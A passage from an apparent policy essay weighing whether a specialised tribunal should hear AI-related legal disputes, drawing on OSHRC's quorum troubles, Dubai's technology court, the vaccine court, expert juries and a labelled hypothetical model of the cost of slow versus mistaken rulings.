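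The commissioners, whose rulings guide later cases, have almost stopped deciding cases. They need two members to decide anything, and OSHRC lost its second in April 2023, according to Ogletree Deakins' *New Challenges Loom for OSHA and OSHRC Amid Quorum Issues*. It still had only one in April 2026. It decided no cases in the 2024 fiscal year, and the only one it closed in 2025 was a settlement. The average age of cases awaiting review rose from 12 months in 2023 to 26 in 2025. In June 2026, 36 cases were waiting and the commission closed none, according to OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for June 2026* (2026).

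Over the five years to 2025, the commission had fewer than three members more than 75% of the time and only one member 40% of the time, according to OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. It was also slow when it had enough members. It finished clearing a backlog of decades-old cases only in 2011, according to Safety+Health's *Hearing tackles OSHRC efficiency concerns*. Since 2015, the average review has gone from under 18 months to over two years, although the number of cases fell by more than half (Canby First's *Federal Worker-Safety Commission Has Zero Members as Case Backlog Grows*).

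Congress designed the federal worker safety commission to decide cases promptly, but its delays have in effect let employers leave hazards in place. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) found that employers do not have to pay the fine or fix the hazard while a case is under review. The stalled cases it identified included one over the death of a 16-year-old worker at a poultry plant.

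Most workplace cases avoid this problem because the judge's decision becomes final if no commissioner orders a review. But an unreviewed decision does not bind the other judges. Without a quorum, OSHRC can still end disputes but cannot set precedent, and precedent matters more for a new technology. Its sister commission for mines was also set to lose its quorum in August 2026, when two members' terms expired, because the Trump administration had fired another member in May (Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026)).

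An AI commission would be at least as exposed to losing its quorum, since a president or Senate that disliked its rulings could leave its seats empty. Congress could limit the damage by sending cases to an appeals court whenever the commission has lacked a quorum for, say, 60 days.

A larger problem is that OSHRC depends on OSHA, which writes safety standards and sends inspectors to enforce them. No American agency writes standards for chatbots, so an AI commission would have no citations to review until Congress created such an agency. Dominguez Braswell accepts that AI may be too broad for this structure.

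### Dubai's court and the limits of consent

The closest thing to an AI court already operating is in Dubai. In 2021, the courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own English-language legal system, set up a division for disputes about AI, big data, blockchain, drones and similar technology, according to the Dubai Media Office. Companies elsewhere can agree in their contracts to use these courts. Michael Black, the judge in charge, said in 2023 that he was "in no doubt that the wave is coming" (Al Amir (2023), in *How Dubai's digital economy court aims to combat cryptocurrency fraud*).

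The division's best-known order so far came in October 2025, when Black froze $456 million worldwide in a dispute over the reserves behind the cryptocurrency TrueUSD. The division has not become known for any ruling on harm from AI. People harmed by deepfakes and chatbots rarely have a negotiated contract that sends their disputes to a court in Dubai.

William Landes and Richard Posner's *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979) explains why tribunals that rely on consent tend to produce few rules. The parties pay for a decision in their own dispute, while the benefit of a clear precedent goes mostly to strangers. The parties may even prefer a vague or secret decision. A mediated settlement leaves no ruling at all. The American Arbitration Association's *Mediation* recommends mediation for AI disputes on the grounds that judges and juries probably lack the technical expertise, but the association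 sells mediation.

Congress can make a tribunal compulsory and still respect the right to a jury by letting claimants who reject its decision sue. It has done this for vaccine injuries since the late 1980s. People who say a vaccine injured them must file first with special masters at a federal court in Washington, who decide without a jury, and can sue afterwards within limits. The statute gives the special masters 240 days to decide, but in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom found that cases often took years, partly because the two sides fought hard over whether the vaccine had caused the injury. A tribunal for chatbot injuries would also have to decide what caused the injury, with less settled science.

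### Experts for ordinary courts

Dominguez Braswell's advisory body would answer technical questions and leave the decision to the judge. Copyright law already has a small version of this. If one side says that a copyright registration knowingly contained false information, the judge must ask the Copyright Office whether it would have refused the registration had it known.

Judges can also get technical help without a new tribunal. Brookings' *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation* describes technical advisers, court-appointed experts, and tutorials in which the parties or experts teach the judge how a system works. Both sides can question a court-appointed expert under oath, but an adviser usually does not testify, so Brookings recommends limits on what the adviser reads and does.

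Those limits also affect speed. In December 1997 the judge in an earlier Microsoft case appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig to examine the technical dispute and propose findings. Microsoft objected. The D.C. Circuit suspended the appointment within two months and later ruled that the judge had handed over too much of his own work.

Kevin Frazier, another law professor, argues for expert juries in *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, published in The Regulatory Review. He starts from a 1980 Third Circuit ruling that a case can be too complex for a jury to decide rationally. The court looked at the size of the case, the difficulty of the concepts and how hard it is to separate the issues. Frazier thinks AI suits will often be that complex, and that courts should then choose jurors with relevant knowledge. He cites a jury of cooks and fishmongers that tried a seller of bad food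 in 1394, and a 1987 Delaware statute that lets either side in a complex civil case ask for a special jury.

The Third Circuit's solution for cases too complex for a jury, though, was a trial before a judge, and few courts have followed it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Silicon Valley, had rejected an exception for complex cases a year earlier. Federal law also requires courts to pick jurors at random from a fair cross-section of the community, so Frazier's plan would need a new statute.

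Frazier's example of a hard AI question is the radio host's libel suit against OpenAI, which a judge ended without a jury. An expert jury would save little time, because most of the delay comes before the trial. Expert advisers would also save little time. In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, the parties spent most of a year arguing over who could see which records, and technical training would not have resolved that dispute.

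*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes a European body for AI cases that lower courts could consult about new principles, as national courts now do with the EU's Court of Justice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The paper warns that even five days may be too long. A New York City Bar subcommittee has AI courts on its list of subjects, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026).

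### What is an AI case?

Someone would have to decide which disputes belong in the tribunal. In *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu, Hutson and their colleagues tried to sort AI disputes in American federal courts. They found 727 opinions that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. After reading them, they excluded 168, nearly a quarter, because AI was not central to the dispute.

The remaining 559 opinions covered many different areas of law. About 29% of the classified opinions concerned intellectual property, 18% consumer protection, 9% data protection, and 8% injuries and other harmful conduct. Another 27% were about AI as a tool in legal proceedings. Outside that last group, about 40% of the opinions said only that a system used AI. Judges mostly decided these cases under existing law.

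That matters because the hard part of an AI case is often the ordinary law involved, not the AI. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called *Ross* "an ordinary copyright case". In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued more generally that although many cases involve horses, including sales, injuries and vets' mistakes, a course on horse law would teach students less than courses on contract and negligence. A judge on an AI tribunal would likewise need to know areas of law as different as copyright and product liability.

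Vague jurisdiction would also give defendants another issue to dispute. A.F.'s family spent seven months arguing with Character.AI over who should hear their case, and Getty spent thirty months in Delaware on a similar question. If the tribunal covered any product that "uses AI", a company could spend a year disputing whether a spam filter counts. A list of specific claims, such as unauthorised voice cloning, would cause fewer of these disputes but would leave out new kinds of product.

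However, a narrow tribunal might have too little to do. The opinions Yu and Hutson studied span twenty years, although the yearly number has more than doubled since 2023. Only about one in eight of those outside legal proceedings involved generative AI. By comparison, OSHRC's judges received 1,615 new cases in 2025. Volume also depends on the country. Chinese courts finished 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025 (Cao, 2026, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*).

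If an AI tribunal had few cases, its handful of judges would see the same companies again and again. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) shows how such "repeat players" can shape the law without any improper influence. They settle the cases they expect to lose and take the promising ones to judgment, so the published precedents come from cases that suited them. Character.AI and Google settled *Garcia* before a higher court could review Judge Conway's reasoning. Repeat players would find this easier in one tribunal than across a hundred courts, because a single favourable precedent would apply everywhere. The Federal Circuit's early tendency to favour patent owners is a milder warning about specialised courts. An AI tribunal could reduce the problem by drawing its judges from ordinary courts for a few years at a time, though they would have less expertise.

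### The cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake

Whether a faster tribunal would be worth having depends on how much worse its decisions are and how long its mistakes last. A simple formula brings these together:

*Cost = (harm per month without a rule × months to the ruling) + (chance of error × cost per month of a wrong rule × months until someone corrects it)*

The numbers in this example are made up. Each month without a rule on some AI question does 1 unit of harm, and each month under a wrong rule does 2, because people plan around the mistake. A fast tribunal rules after 3 months and is wrong 30% of the time, while a slow court rules after 36 months and is wrong 10% of the time.

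If a higher court corrects mistakes after 24 months, the fast tribunal causes 3 + (0.3 × 2 × 24) = 17.4 units of harm and the slow court causes 36 + (0.1 × 2 × 24) = 40.8. If correction takes 96 months, the fast tribunal causes 60.6 units and the slow court 55.2. The two cause equal harm when a mistake lasts 82.5 months, or just under seven years.

Some real corrections have taken much less time than that, and others much more. Europe's patent court took about five months to lift the order against NanoString. The Federal Circuit had been open for about 25 years when the Supreme Court corrected its tendency to favour patent owners.

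| Months until a mistake is corrected | Fast tribunal (made-up units) | Slow court (made-up units) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 37.0 |
| 24 | 17.4 | 40.8 |
| 96 | 60.6 | 55.2 |
| 300 | 183.0 | 96.0 |

Once a tribunal rules quickly, nearly all the remaining harm comes from mistakes that take a long time to correct. In the 24-month example, halving the time to the first ruling would reduce the harm by 1.5 units, while halving the time to correction would reduce it by 7.2. Designers of an AI tribunal should therefore put at least as much effort into the appeal as into the first hearing. Congress neglected the appeal when it gave the US patent board a deadline but set none for the appeals court.

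An appeal corrects mistakes only if someone brings it and the higher court looks closely. Neither side appealed the Hangzhou ruling on the chatbot's promise, and American courts generally don't correct an arbitrator's legal errors. A tribunal for small claims might need a public official who can appeal an important ruling when the parties have no reason to.

The answer also depends on the other numbers. If the loss from having no rule is only 0.3 a month, perhaps because companies are signing licences in the meantime, the break-even point drops from nearly seven years to about two. A smaller gap in accuracy also favours speed. The 20-point gap here is much wider than the three or four points Petkun estimated for federal judges, but those judges were deciding only six months sooner, compared with 33 months here.

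In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Easterbrook argued that judges should lean towards allowing a business practice when in doubt, because wrongly condemning one is harder to correct than wrongly allowing one. If judges allow a harmful practice, he argued, its high profits attract competitors and it will often fade. But companies stop using a practice once judges condemn it, so if it was useful, no new case comes along to show the error.

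This argument fits some AI disputes better than others. If an appeals court wrongly banned training on news articles, developers would drop the method and courts would see little new evidence of its benefits. But competition doesn't protect a woman depicted in a deepfake, because she was never the company's customer. The economist Jonathan Baker has also disputed the premise in antitrust, noting that monopolies can last for decades and that courts do overturn bad precedents.

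A wrong ruling that allows a harmful practice may also be no worse than no ruling, because the practice continues either way. If a wrong rule did 1 unit of harm a month instead of 2, the fast tribunal would do better unless its mistakes lasted almost 14 years.

Precedents also lose value as they age. Landes and Posner, in *Legal Precedent* (1976), treated past decisions as a kind of capital that grows with new cases and wears down as law and society change. Using citations, they found that Supreme Court decisions kept their value longer than appeals court decisions, probably because the Supreme Court's are more general. A ruling on whether one company's image filter was good enough might be useless after two upgrades, while a ruling on whether training an AI model counts as copying could last for decades. A fast tribunal's mistakes therefore do less lasting damage on narrow questions, which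 are also the questions where a late ruling is least useful.

Louis Kaplow's *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994) argues that a more accurate finding improves people's conduct only if they could have predicted it when they acted. Three more years of evidence about how often ChatGPT reproduced articles cannot change how OpenAI trained its models in 2022, but it can improve the rule that later developers follow. Accuracy therefore matters most where a decision will become a precedent. A tribunal that only awards money in small disputes can be less exact.

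### Rules without a tribunal

Wilf-Townsend suggests substitutes for court rulings, including agency rules, clear statutory limits on liability, safe harbours, independent auditors and faster court procedure. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps.

Kaplow compared rules written in advance with case-by-case decisions in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A detailed rule takes more work to write, but people can then follow it without a lawsuit. It is the better choice when the same situation comes up often, as with cloned voices. When situations are rare and varied, lawmakers who write detailed rules waste effort on cases that never happen.

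China's Supreme People's Court used this approach without creating an AI tribunal. Its 2026 Opinions divide responsibility for accidents between drivers, carmakers and the suppliers of self-driving systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026). American federal judges cannot issue such rules because the Constitution limits them to deciding actual disputes, so Congress or a state legislature would have to write them.

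Statutes don't end litigation. In 1998 Congress gave websites a safe harbour from copyright claims over what their users upload, if they remove infringing material when the owner complains. Viacom sued YouTube in 2007 over whether the site qualified, and the case lasted seven years. YouTube kept growing during the case, partly because it had a plausible claim to the statute's protection, so the safe harbour reduced the damage from slow courts without making them faster.

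Since 2024, Utah's AI office has been able to agree with a company to reduce penalties and allow time to fix problems while the state studies the product. The first agreement covered a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The state can revise such an agreement more easily than a court can revise a precedent. But each agreement protects only one company, and it may leave an injured user with less compensation.

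Congress can also speed up litigation over a single question. Its April 2024 law to force the sale or closure of TikTok in the United States sent all challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. TikTok sued on May 7. The appeals court ruled on December 6, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, a little over eight months after the suit began. No AI dispute in the United States has produced a binding national answer so quickly. The case needed no trial, and the legal question was fairly well defined. Justice Gorsuch still complained that the Court had only a fortnight to settle a major free speech case. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, so the fast ruling changed little for TikTok's users.

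A similar route for fair use would need more evidence than the TikTok case did. Congress could require the trial judge to gather it within, say, nine months, decide fair use first and send that ruling straight to an appeals court, which would have to hear the appeal. In *Ross* the early appeal took 19 months, including four to get permission, so even a guaranteed appeal would need its own deadline. On the made-up numbers above, this is probably the best option, because it shortens both the wait for a rule and how long a mistaken one lasts, and it leaves the decision with generalist judges.

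The important rules for injury claims are usually state law. Most state supreme courts will answer a single legal question for a federal appeals court, and many will do so for a federal trial judge. The answer often takes about a year, and it binds every court in the state. Florida accepts questions only from appeals courts, so Judge Conway could not ask its supreme court in 2025 whether a chatbot app is a product. That limit is in the state constitution, so voters would have to approve an amendment to change it.
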